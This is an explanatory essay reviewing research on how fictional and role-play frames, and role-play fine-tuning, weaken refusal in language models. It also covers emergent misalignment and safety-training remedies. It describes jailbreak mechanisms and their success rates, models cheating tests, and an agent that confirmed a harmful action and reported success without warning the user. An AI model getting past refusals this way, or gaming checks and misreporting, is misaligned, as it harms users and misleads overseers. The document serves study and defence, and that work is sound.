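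The researchers made all these models for their experiments. Uncensored models that people download may have gone through several rounds of tuning or be merges of other models, so their harm signals could have changed more. Still, the evidence suggests that when an uncensored model plays the crooked accountant, its internal states probably still mark the request as harmful.

A provider that lets customers fine-tune its hosted models could monitor that signal at the end of each request and catch harmful ones even after refusals have weakened. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector. In one model, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that had been reworded to be persuasive, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A local model would have such a check only if its user installed one, and someone who chose the model because it doesn't refuse has little reason to do so.

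## Why does a fictional frame weaken refusal in safety-trained models?

A fictional frame seems to work mainly by weakening the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. In one experiment, four safety-trained models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests without a role-play frame and at most 10.4% with one, although their internal states still marked the framed requests as harmful. Fine-tuning on harmless data has a similar effect but changes the model's weights, whereas a frame changes only the text, so the model can refuse again in a new chat without it.

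Not every model reacts this way. Some refuse about as often whatever role or purpose the prompt gives, and a few become more cautious.

### Two explanations from 2023

Soon after ChatGPT's release, people began sharing jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed.

One reason is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a crooked accountant advises a client. Instruction tuning favours writing the scene because the user asked for it. Text prediction also favours it, because crooked characters in novels rarely refuse to give such advice. Only safety training favours a refusal. Wei and colleagues cited a role-play prompt,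 widely shared at the time, as an example of this conflict.

The other reason is mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do. A base model is trained on an enormous amount of fiction, but later safety training uses few refusal examples, which may be mostly plain requests. The model might then learn to refuse a direct question about hiding income but not the same question in a screenplay.

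The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is coverage, developers can add harmful requests in fictional form to the safety training. If the problem is competing goals, extra examples may help less, because other parts of training still reward staying in the story. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not resolve the conflict between goals and could widen the gap in coverage, because larger models gain abilities that safety training doesn't cover.

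Wei and colleagues tested their ideas by using them to design new jailbreaks for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The new prompts drew on-topic answers to all 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' safety tests, and to more than 96% of all the requests tried. Control versions, which kept a prompt's general form but removed the feature meant to create the conflict, failed. This is good evidence that competing goals can defeat refusal. It is weaker evidence about fiction, because a story can involve both of the problems they proposed at once and few of the tests used a story. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its accuracy, and the models they tested are now more than three years old.

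### Where the harm signal fades

Like fine-tuning, a fictional frame could either keep the model from recognizing harm or weaken its response to it. To find out which, Chowdhury and colleagues looked inside four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 14B). For each harmful request they took from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. For example, the harmful request might ask how to hide income from the tax office, and the harmless one how to report it. They gave the models both requests in plain form and inside each of four role-play frames.

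As with the refusal direction, the researchers subtracted the average internal state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Both requests in a pair share a topic and a frame, so the subtraction removes much of what those contribute and leaves a signal of harm. If $r$ is this signal for plain requests and $\delta$ is the signal for framed ones, the score below measures how much of the plain signal survives:

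$$\text{score} = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\langle r, r\rangle}$$

A score of 1 means the framed signal is as strong as the plain one in the plain signal's direction, and 0 means it has no component in that direction. If each state had only two numbers and the plain signal were (4, 0), a framed signal of (3, 1) would score 12/16, or 0.75, and one of (0.4, 1) would score 1.6/16, or 0.1.

Chowdhury and colleagues call the score "harmfulness retention" when they measure it over the tokens of the request, and "refusal transfer" when they measure it at the start of the assistant's turn. The table gives scores for requests that the models refused in plain form, split by whether the models still refused them in the fictional frame.

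| Models and requests | At the request, refusal lost | At the assistant start, refusal lost | At the assistant start, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Gemma alone, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Gemma alone, HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

At least three-quarters of the signal remained at the request even when the frame defeated refusal, so the fiction had not hidden the harm. Most of the loss appeared at the assistant start, where the signal was weak even when the model refused and weaker when it did not. Both its size and its direction changed. In Gemma, on AdvBench, the signal kept about 95% of its size at the request but only 25% at the assistant start.

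This fits the earlier finding that models have separate signals for harm and refusal. It also counts against the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, in which a model fails to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form. But the same pattern would also appear if safety training taught a model to recognise harm in many settings and refuse in only a few, so the scores don't show which of the two explanations is right.

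Position could account for part of the drop. A model reads from left to right, so its states at the request reflect only the text up to that point, while its states at the start of the assistant turn can reflect the whole frame. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore describe a pattern of weakening and don't claim to have found the mechanism behind it.

Some of the replies that replaced refusals neither refused nor complied, so the fall in the refusal rate to 10.4% or less doesn't mean the models gave harmful help with all the other requests.

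### Putting the signal back

If the weakened signal causes the loss of refusal, restoring it should make the model refuse again. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by adding the missing part of the signal to each state $h$ at the assistant start:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(r - \delta)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In the two-number example, the signal changed from (4, 0) to (0.4, 1), so a correction with $\alpha = 1$ adds (3.6, −1). The prompt, including the frame, stays the same.

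With some settings, the correction restored refusal for 100% of the requests that the models had refused in plain form but answered inside the fictional frame. The opposite change, weakening the signal in plain requests, stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. These results show that the models' internal states at the start of the assistant's turn influence refusal, rather than merely correlating with it. But the 100% figure probably overstates how well a correction would work on new requests, because it comes from the most successful settings and the researchers tested the corrections on the same requests they used to calculate them.

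Later tests kept the two sets of requests apart and used corrections for individual parts of a frame. The best of these reduced harmful compliance in Gemma by about 72 percentage points on average, while others had almost no effect. The corrections also made the models refuse harmless requests, with one type raising such refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

The researchers then looked for the parts of Llama responsible. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. When the researchers replaced the outputs of just three heads with those the same heads produced without one part of the frame, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. They suspected that these heads distinguish acting out a scene from analysing it, but the heads' effect also changed between wordings of the same instruction, so what they respond to is still unknown.

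### A missing system message

In the main comparison, plain requests to the Llama and Qwen models came with a system message describing the model as a helpful assistant, but framed requests did not. Some of the fall in refusal could be due to the missing message rather than the frame.

Even a brief description of a polite assistant made the base model Pythia refuse far more often. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt also improved how Claude Mythos 5.1, a far more capable model, handled harm. The message that Chowdhury and colleagues removed was much blander than those instructions, so its effect may have been small, but they didn't measure it separately.

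Gemma is a cleaner comparison because its chat format has no place for a system message, so nothing was removed. It shows the same pattern as the other models (last two rows of the table). One model can't establish how much the missing message mattered in the others. But when the researchers tested parts of the frames separately, they kept the system message the same, and the frames still raised harmful compliance considerably. The missing message is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

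A smaller problem is that no one outside the team checked the harmless requests. One was harmful and another was garbled. Removing both changed the results of the later tests by less than one percentage point.

The frames were also more elaborate than the words "as a joke". Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar pattern with program-generated role-play prompts, but they didn't test a light comic frame. They also found that the effect of one part of a frame depends on the other parts, so a short phrase may not always have the same effect.

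### Recognising the risk and helping anyway

Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-Doing*, a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues, which found that models in role-play can comply with harmful requests even when their written reasoning acknowledges the risk. Qin and colleagues analyse this as moral disengagement, a term from psychology for the ways people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. In a story, a character's motives or an imaginary setting could provide such an excuse. The comparison helps describe the text a model writes, but it doesn't establish that the model has a conscience.

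The gap also appears outside fiction. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer by reading its screens and choosing actions. When asked whether to go ahead, agents that reasoned first chose to stop on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks, but on only 9% to 15% of harmless versions. When they carried out the tasks, they often confirmed the harmful action anyway. One agent noted "a potential safety issue" in its reasoning, but confirmed the action and reported success without warning the user.

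*SEAM* acknowledges that written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it may not reflect what drives the action. Some of the failures may also have a simpler cause, which is that agents weren't using everything they had read when they acted. They were much worse at judging tasks when an important fact had appeared on an earlier screen.

In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It?*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) measured separately whether eight models recognised and refused requests for help with research misconduct in ordinary chats. They used the 1,080 misconduct requests in *SciIntBench* and 270 legitimate ones. They first asked each model whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, then separately gave it the request itself. Of the requests with the most carefully hidden misconduct, the models recognised 91% but refused only 33%.

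Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% of all the misconduct requests it had recognised, and GPT-4o with 72.5%. The models also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct, so their recognition was less precise than the 91% suggests. A model that judges a request correctly when asked may not make that judgement when it is only told to do the work.

This last possibility helps explain two further results. Instructing the models to assess each request before responding raised refusals of misconduct from 58% to 87%, and wrongful refusals of legitimate requests from 2% to 6%. Reminding them of the principles of responsible research raised the two rates to 86% and 4%. The models could evidently make the necessary judgement, but did so much more reliably when prompted to. That resembles competing objectives, with the instruction to do a task usually outweighing the reason not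 to.

Turning an instruction into a question about whether the action was acceptable also raised refusal, from 52% to 88%. These are different tasks, though, because a model can answer the question with "no", while following the instruction means producing the improper text. The increase therefore shows how much the form of a request matters, but not that the models became more careful about the same task.

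### When role or purpose matters more than content

Two 2026 studies varied the role or purpose in a prompt separately from the content of the request. In both, the role or purpose generally had the larger effect.

In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to deflect an opponent's claim with a misleading argument, such as attacking the person who made it. The 80 claims ranged from football results to the abolition of the US Electoral College. Averaged over models and prompts, refusal rates varied by only 11 percentage points between claims (19.3% to 30.3%), but changing the stated purpose could move a single model's rate by nearly 100 points.

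GPT-5.5 refused 99.9% of the requests when the user openly stated an intent to manipulate people, and none when the user gave one particular benign purpose. Claude Opus 4.7's corresponding refusal rates were 66.2% and 0.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused almost no requests, whatever the stated purpose, so there were hardly any refusals for a frame to reverse.

These models do respond to content. The claims differed in topic and truth, but every request was for the same kind of rhetorical trick. Changing the type of trick, a more important difference in content, could move refusal by more than 80 points. It also makes sense to refuse someone who says they want to manipulate people more often than someone with a benign purpose, because the harm in such a trick lies mostly in how people use it. Under the benign purpose, 89% to 99% of each model's responses named the trick they contained,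 which makes them less useful for deception. Two other models scored the responses, and no person checked their labels.

Giving the model a personality, rather than giving the user a purpose, can also reduce refusal. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a classic psychology task that involves dividing points between members of its own group and another group. Some groups were named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, and others had invented names assigned by coin toss. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the psychological study. The table gives the share of trials the model refused.

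| Groups | Study named | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Painters | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The two personalities are near opposites, yet both made the model refuse less in every row, so having a character at all may matter more here than what the character is like. Bose didn't test this directly. Doing so would require a character with a name but no personality. Naming the study raised refusals for the painters' groups and lowered them for the invented ones, perhaps because it made clear that the invented case was a harmless exercise.

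The experiment tested one model on dividing points between imaginary groups. Few people would call that task harmful, so the personality mainly removed over-refusal. The result doesn't show that a one-sentence personality would have the same effect on a request for help with fraud.

### Evidence that refusal can hold

Other research has found refusal much harder to shift. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) wanted to train Qwen 3 8B to explain how a system prompt affected its refusals. They had GPT-5 write prompts giving the user different roles, such as an assistant at a children's after-school club, and combined them with more than 20,000 harmful and harmless requests. Refusal was "highly stable across system prompts". The model refused almost every adversarial request whatever the role, which left too little change to explain.

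A difference in the prompts may explain why this result appears to contradict Chowdhury and colleagues, who found that role-play frames removed most refusals in a larger model from the same family. Guo and colleagues' prompts described the user and left the model as the Assistant, whereas in role-play the model takes on another character. Work on the Assistant Axis found that harmful answers become more common as a model moves away from its default character, and a sentence about the user may not move it far.

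That can't be the whole explanation, because the purposes in Kanke's prompts also described the user and had very large effects. The type of request may explain the difference. Whether a misleading argument is a fair request can depend on the user's purpose, but many harmful requests remain dangerous whoever makes them. The stability finding also comes from one small model, and Guo and colleagues were studying explanations, not how well refusal withstands role-play.

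A model that takes on a character may still not adopt the character's values. *RoleCDE* (2026) gives role-playing models dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with the ones the model learned in training. Several widely used models tended to follow their training, even when given explicit instructions about the role. This tendency depended heavily on the type of role but little on the difficulty of the dilemma. A model playing the crooked accountant might therefore sound convincing but still have him choose to file an honest return.

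A role can also make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) assigns models social roles such as a mother or a judge, then uses critics, which also have assigned roles, to review and improve the answers. On a collection of harmful requests, this cut unsafe outputs from DeepSeek-V3 from 81.4% to 3.6%. The critics may account for much of the drop, so it doesn't measure the effect of the role alone. The result is still consistent with the character account, which predicts that a frame weakens refusal only if it makes a more compliant speaker more likely, and a judge is unlikely to give advice on evading tax.

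### More recent frontier models

Current models don't all respond to context in the same direction. *CyberDualEval* (2026) measures whether models help with acceptable cybersecurity tasks and refuse risky ones. When one experiment added four realistic explanations of the user's situation to 50 tasks, the responses of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model changed little.

GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without an explanation, but 20.8% to 50.6% with one, depending on the explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request in all conditions, but the explanations made it less helpful with acceptable tasks. It helped with 53.4% of these without an explanation and 37.0% to 50.7% with one. It may have treated a statement meant to reassure it as a warning sign.

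These explanations were claims about the user, not stories, so the figures don't measure how the same models would respond to a fictional crooked accountant. The large differences between models of similar ability do suggest that developers can change how sensitive a model is to context. Progress isn't steady, though. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

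Stricter safeguards can also block harmless fiction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests how well AI tools help people design interactive stories, found that Claude Fable 5 would not answer four of the benchmark's harmless creative prompts, even after repeated attempts. It attributes these failures to the provider's safety filters, which classified the prompts as "violative cyber content".

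## What does training for role-play do to refusal?

Training a model to speak as a character usually makes it refuse less, especially if the character is a villain. In the largest experiment below, researchers tuned 95 copies of one safety-trained model, each to a different character. The copies refused 75% of harmful requests on average, compared with 98% for the original. Unlike the effect of a role-play frame, this drop in refusals carries over into every new chat.

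A model that refuses less may have become more obedient or better at acting without becoming malicious. What it learns from bad behaviour in its training text seems to depend on whether the text presents that behaviour as something the user asked for.

### Why people tune models on fiction

Many people want open-weight models for role-play. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of hosted models, and found that role-play made up more than half of open-weight model use.

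That figure covers hosted models, and OpenRouter wrote the study with one of its investors. An automatic classifier sorted a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, and its role-play category included adult content. The study is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show what people do with models at home.

To tune a model for role-play, developers take a character's lines from scripts and novels, or have a stronger model write replies in the character's voice. They then train the model on these replies as in instruction tuning, with a description of the character added to the request. This makes the character's replies more likely, whether or not they are safe. If the character never refuses in the examples, training penalizes refusals.

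Some role-play data do contain refusals. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, mention an earlier dataset in which Beethoven declines to write a Python program, but this teaches the model what Beethoven wouldn't know rather than which requests are dangerous.

### One model, 95 characters

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B for each of 95 characters from RoleBench, a public collection of character dialogue. In the researchers' example, the model playing Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, uses his playful tone to justify harmful actions.

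Training for role-play lowered the models' average refusal rate on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench from 98.46% to 74.78%, as judged by GPT-4o, and raised their average role-play score from 19.62 to 27.32. That score measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference answer, so it is only a rough guide to the quality of the role-play.

Part of the loss may be unrelated to characters, since Cao and colleagues found that harmless general data can also weaken refusal. But models given the same kind of training differed widely in how often they refused. The one tuned to Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests. Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, Stephen Hawking 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94.0%. The character account predicts this pattern if training makes a character with few scruples the likely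 speaker.

These figures measure only refusal, because the researchers did not score the replies for usefulness. A model playing Freddy Krueger, for example, might answer a request with threats and no useful information.

### Finding the risky examples

Zhao, Hu and colleagues also developed a training method meant to restore refusals while keeping the model's role-play ability. The first step is to look for risky examples in the role-play data. These can be hard to spot because their dialogue may contain nothing harmful.

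The method compares the original model with two altered versions of it. One has a description of the character in its system prompt, and the other has the same description plus instructions that make it less safe. Each training reply $y$ to a user's message $x$ gets two scores:

$$s_{\text{role}} = \log\frac{P_{\text{role}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log\frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

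The method flags a reply as risky if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Suppose the original model gives a reply a probability of 0.01, the role version 0.03 and the unsafe version 0.05. The role score is about 1.1 and the unsafe score about 1.6, so the method flags the reply. Both formulas divide by the original model's probability, so the method flags a reply whenever the unsafe version is more likely than the role version to produce it.

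The model still trains on every example, but a penalty keeps its predictions close to the original model's on the flagged ones:

$$L = L_{\text{role-play}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{new}} \,\big\|\, P_{\text{original}}\big)_{\text{flagged}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method flagged about 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's. Gaston's flagged lines tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than his others, which suggests that the way a character speaks can weaken refusal even when the subject is harmless.

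The researchers tested the method on ten characters and three models. The table gives average refusal across three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before tuning | After ordinary role-play tuning | After tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The method recovered between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals, and the role-play scores stayed about the same as with ordinary tuning. But the penalty itself mattered more than the choice of examples. When the researchers applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples, Llama refused 82.9% of harmful requests. Staying close to the original model on some of the data therefore accounted for about 10 of the 14 percentage points Llama recovered, and selecting the examples added about four.

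### The cost of a convincing villain

Tang, Chen and colleagues (*The Rise of Darkness*, 2025) tested the effect of training on villains' dialogue more directly. They classed 21 of RoleBench's 95 characters as villains, including Hannibal Lecter and HAL 9000, and trained versions of Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of dialogue. Each mixture had about 25,000 examples, and the share from villains ranged from zero to half.

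As the villains' share grew, the models became better at matching a character's knowledge and style but scored worse on offensiveness and bias. Because the total never changed, extra training can't explain the result. However, the safety scores came from multiple-choice questions, such as whether a remark is offensive, so they don't measure refusal. A low score could mean that the model had become a worse judge or that it was answering as a villain would.

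Rewarding better role-play can worsen the trade-off between role-play and safety. Tang and colleagues used three standard preference-training methods to train Llama on pairs of better and worse role-play replies. All three raised its average role-play score, from 0.593 to between 0.614 and 0.632, and lowered its safety score, from 0.550 to between 0.390 and 0.482. Results for Mistral Nemo 12B were mixed.

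The danger is greatest when a user's question touches on the villain's story. A model playing the Joker can discuss the weather safely and stay in character, but that is harder when the user asks about his crimes. Tang and colleagues call this "risk coupling", and their method gives safety more weight when the coupling is strong.

First, two scoring models rate each training reply for safety and for role-play. The ratings go into the training text just before the reply, so the model learns to write a pair of target ratings and then a reply to match them. A second stage concentrates on villains. It measures the coupling $G$, from 0 to 1, by comparing each question with typical confrontational questions that GPT-4 wrote for the characters. The average weight on safety is then:

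$$\mu = w_{\min} + (w_{\max}-w_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(G-0.5)}}$$

The weight is halfway between its minimum and maximum at $G = 0.5$ and rises with $G$ at a rate set by $k$. For each of 4,886 villain examples, the model generates 20 replies under these weights, and the researchers train it further on the replies that score as safe.

| Model and training | Safety | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 0.550 | 0.593 |
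| Llama 3 8B, both stages | 0.649 | 0.633 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, ordinary | 0.645 | 0.673 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, first stage only | 0.680 | 0.711 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, both stages | 0.722 | 0.644 |

Llama became safer and better at role-play. Mistral did too after the first stage of training, but the second stage made it safer and worse at role-play, leaving it below the level reached with ordinary training.

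The sample conversations show two ways to make a villain safer. When asked whether he draws the line anywhere, the Joker from ordinary training says he has no use for lines, while the new version says he wouldn't hurt children. A writer might not want this milder character. The change to Hannibal Lecter is more encouraging, because the ordinary version gave practical details of a crime, while the new one stayed sinister by speaking in metaphors. Most fiction would lose very little from this second kind of change.

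*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) presents a way to keep characters, including immoral ones, closer to their descriptions. It warns that a malicious user could exploit an immoral character and that the risk grows as the portrayal becomes more faithful.

### A kind character can strengthen refusal

Role-play training can also make a model safer. Pang and colleagues had a language model invent an honest, kind and capable person, then answer hundreds of questions from personality tests and a values survey as that person would. They turned these answers into everyday scenes, added 240 refusals of harmful requests, and fine-tuned several base models on the result.

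The rate of harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 94.4% to 2.3% in Gemma 2 2B and from 85.8% to 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on ordinary conversations plus refusals of the same 240 requests cut the rates to 16.7% and 5.2%, so the refusals account for much of the drop and the kind character only for the rest.

The character training made a bigger difference when the researchers started the model's answer with a few agreeable words. Llama then gave harmful answers to 42.6% of requests after the ordinary training, but 16.5% after the character training. It seems to have learned something about how the character behaves, as well as how a refusal begins. The two models that already had safety training gained much less. Averaged over the standard tests, both gave harmful answers slightly more often after the character training than after training on ordinary conversations and refusals. When their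 answers started with the agreeable words, one gave more harmful answers after the character training than after the ordinary training (28.6% against 17.2%), and the other gave fewer (1.9% against 6.7%).

### Obedient, acting and hostile models

A model may give harmful advice for several reasons, though people often just call it "evil". An obedient model does what the user asks. An acting model speaks as a villain because someone has given it that role. A hostile model's default character has turned against people, so it may cause harm even when nobody asks it to.

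The difference is clearest when an honest taxpayer asks a harmless question. The table gives simplified examples.

| Model | "How do I hide income?" | "Play a crooked accountant" | "Which expenses can I deduct?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Explains how | Plays the part and may give real advice | Answers honestly |
| Acting | May refuse outside the story | Plays the part convincingly | Answers honestly once the story is over |
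| Hostile | May refuse or help | May play the part | May give advice meant to get the user fined |

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that hostile models can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or society. A test that counts only refusals could therefore rate a hostile model as safer than an obedient one.

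A model can also fit more than one description. For example, tuning a model on a single villain's lines may make that villain its default character, and it then becomes hard to tell whether the model is acting or hostile.

### The same answer can teach different lessons

The best-known way that a model becomes hostile by default is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Training a model on insecure code makes it malicious in unrelated conversations, unless the training prompts asked for insecure code.

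Marks and colleagues attribute the effect to what the answers imply about the speaker, and they also describe a harmless example. A model trained to use archaic bird names began to give the number of US states as 38. The old names suggested a nineteenth-century speaker, and the model's other answers changed to match.

The effect of a request can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose a malicious programmer would put a security flaw in 50% of programs and an honest one would do so by accident in 1%. If a user asks for a flawed program to use in a lesson, suppose the two would supply it 95% and 90% of the time. The strength of the evidence for malice is the ratio between the two programmers:

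$$\text{flaw not requested: } \frac{0.50}{0.01} = 50 \qquad\qquad \text{flaw requested: } \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06$$

The unrequested flaw is strong evidence of malice, while the requested one is almost none, even if the code is identical.

Two research teams turned this idea into a training technique called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a model trained on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally picks up both habits. But if researchers train it with a system prompt saying that it always speaks Spanish, then remove the prompt, the model often still writes in capitals but almost never in Spanish. Because the prompt already leads the model to write in Spanish, training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

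Tan and colleagues then tried the technique on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another ways of cheating on tasks, and the third only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They asked the trained models eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and a judge model scored the answers. Training with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious, then removing the prompt, greatly reduced hostile answers in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

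The inoculation prompt had to describe the problem. In the insecure-code experiment, a very similar prompt that didn't mention the flaws gave no protection. Inoculation also didn't remove the hostility completely, since some later system prompts could bring it back.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on an evil character's answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. The models became far more hostile than versions trained on advice that was merely wrong, but their general knowledge hardly changed, so the hostility did not come from damage to their abilities.

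The versions trained on wrong advice scored close to zero for hostility, although other studies produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice. Su and colleagues counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or unethical acts, which may explain part of the difference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that hostility within a single model is broad but varies from question to question, and that the original model's internal states help predict which answers will be worst.

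### Does removing refusals make a model malicious?

These findings suggest that removing refusals doesn't usually make a model malicious, although some methods are riskier than others. Training data with the refusals filtered out mostly shows an assistant giving people the help they asked for, which is evidence of obedience. Editing the weights directly involves no example answers, so it gives the model no new evidence about its character.

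The effect of training on answers to harmful requests is less clear. The examples suggest an obedient assistant, because the user asked for the harm, but they may also suggest one that doesn't care who gets hurt, because a decent assistant would have declined. Training on villain dialogue is probably riskiest when nothing in the text identifies it as a performance. Stating the model's role in each example should make the villainy easier to confine to that role.

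The experiments support some of this reasoning. Models trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code learned to write it without becoming broadly hostile. In Reblitz-Richardson's test, suppressing refusal in OLMo 3 7B left its moral judgements almost unchanged, though a model that judges a case well may still behave badly.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found further evidence in *Inoculation Prompting* that obedience and unprompted misbehaviour can change separately, so the same training can make a model better behaved by default and easier to misuse. In one experiment, they trained models on programs that cheated by passing only the test provided. Models whose training prompts asked them to cheat later cheated less when given ordinary prompts. But this kind of training, called inoculation, increased the tendency to misbehave on request in two of the six models tested.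 One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B, also complied more with a standard set of harmful requests, while two other models complied slightly less.

Neither the two inoculation studies nor Su and colleagues tested the uncensored models that people download. Those models have varied and often undocumented training histories, so some may have learned from villain dialogue or other data that could make the default character hostile. A tester could check for hostility by asking such a model for help with an honest tax return, provided the tester could tell malicious advice from an ordinary mistake. Asking how to hide income would reveal little, because an obedient model would answer too.

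## Can safety training hold under fiction and further tuning?

Better safety training can make a model much harder to sway with fiction, but it rarely holds up when someone with the weights retrains the model to comply. Of the methods below that researchers tested this way, only one kept a model refusing without a provider's help, and that model also refused nearly everything else. Removing dangerous knowledge should last longer, because making a model willing to answer doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks. So far, though, partial removal has had at most a modest effect.

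A remedy therefore has to work both under role-play and after retraining. A role-play frame changes only the text the model reads, so the developer's training is still in place and can prepare the model for it. Retraining changes the weights and can undo safety training, either on purpose or by accident, as when an accountancy firm tunes a model on its letters to clients. Most studies test a remedy under only one of these conditions, and few use fiction.

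### Judging the answer instead of the request

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to separate requests it should answer from those it should refuse. A story makes this harder because it gives the request an innocent purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5, based on whether the answer itself would help someone do harm. The paper illustrates the problem with refusal training using o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which fully answered one question about igniting fireworks material but refused a more malicious-sounding one that asked for the same technical details.

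The new training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that reason about the relevant safety policy and then choose one of three responses. These are a full answer, a "safe completion" that gives general guidance without usable detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two scoring models rate each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness ($h$) and one for safety ($s$). The reward is their product:

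$$r = h \times s$$

The crooked accountant example illustrates the effect, using invented scores. A scene containing a workable tax evasion scheme might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earn 0.2. A funny scene in which the accountant boasts about his genius but never explains a usable scheme might score 0.8 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earn 0.8.

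The method suits fiction because a scene rarely needs instructions that work. Wei and colleagues argued that a story puts following instructions in conflict with staying safe. With this method, the model can often do both, and answers that do so earn a higher reward. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a good explanation or a lawful alternative, so a refusal can still earn a fair reward when no safe version of the answer exists.

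OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The old policy ruled out anything that resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one rules out answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so it allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not step-by-step help. But if a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, the model should decline to give even general information.

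Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of answers safe after the new training and 87% after refusal training. The share they called clearly unsafe was a third lower with the new training. They also rated that model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

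In a larger test of about 9,000 prompts, with a model judging the responses, safety improved mainly on requests whose purpose was unclear. A request for a crime scene in a novel would often fall into that group. The new model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illicit help, although its failures tended to be milder.

These results favour the method, but the main experiments did not test fiction separately, so the idea that it works for stories is an inference. Both scoring models read the request along with the answer, so a persuasive frame could raise the safety score of an answer that doesn't deserve it. The experiments didn't cover retraining either.

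OpenAI also publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, the *Model Spec* (2025), whose goals include empowering users and preventing serious harm. Fiction can bring these goals into conflict, because a passage that helps a novelist write a convincing crook might also be useful to a tax evader. Written goals affect a model only through its training and the instructions it receives. The document covers the models behind OpenAI's own products, and it doesn't prevent anyone from retraining a model they have downloaded.

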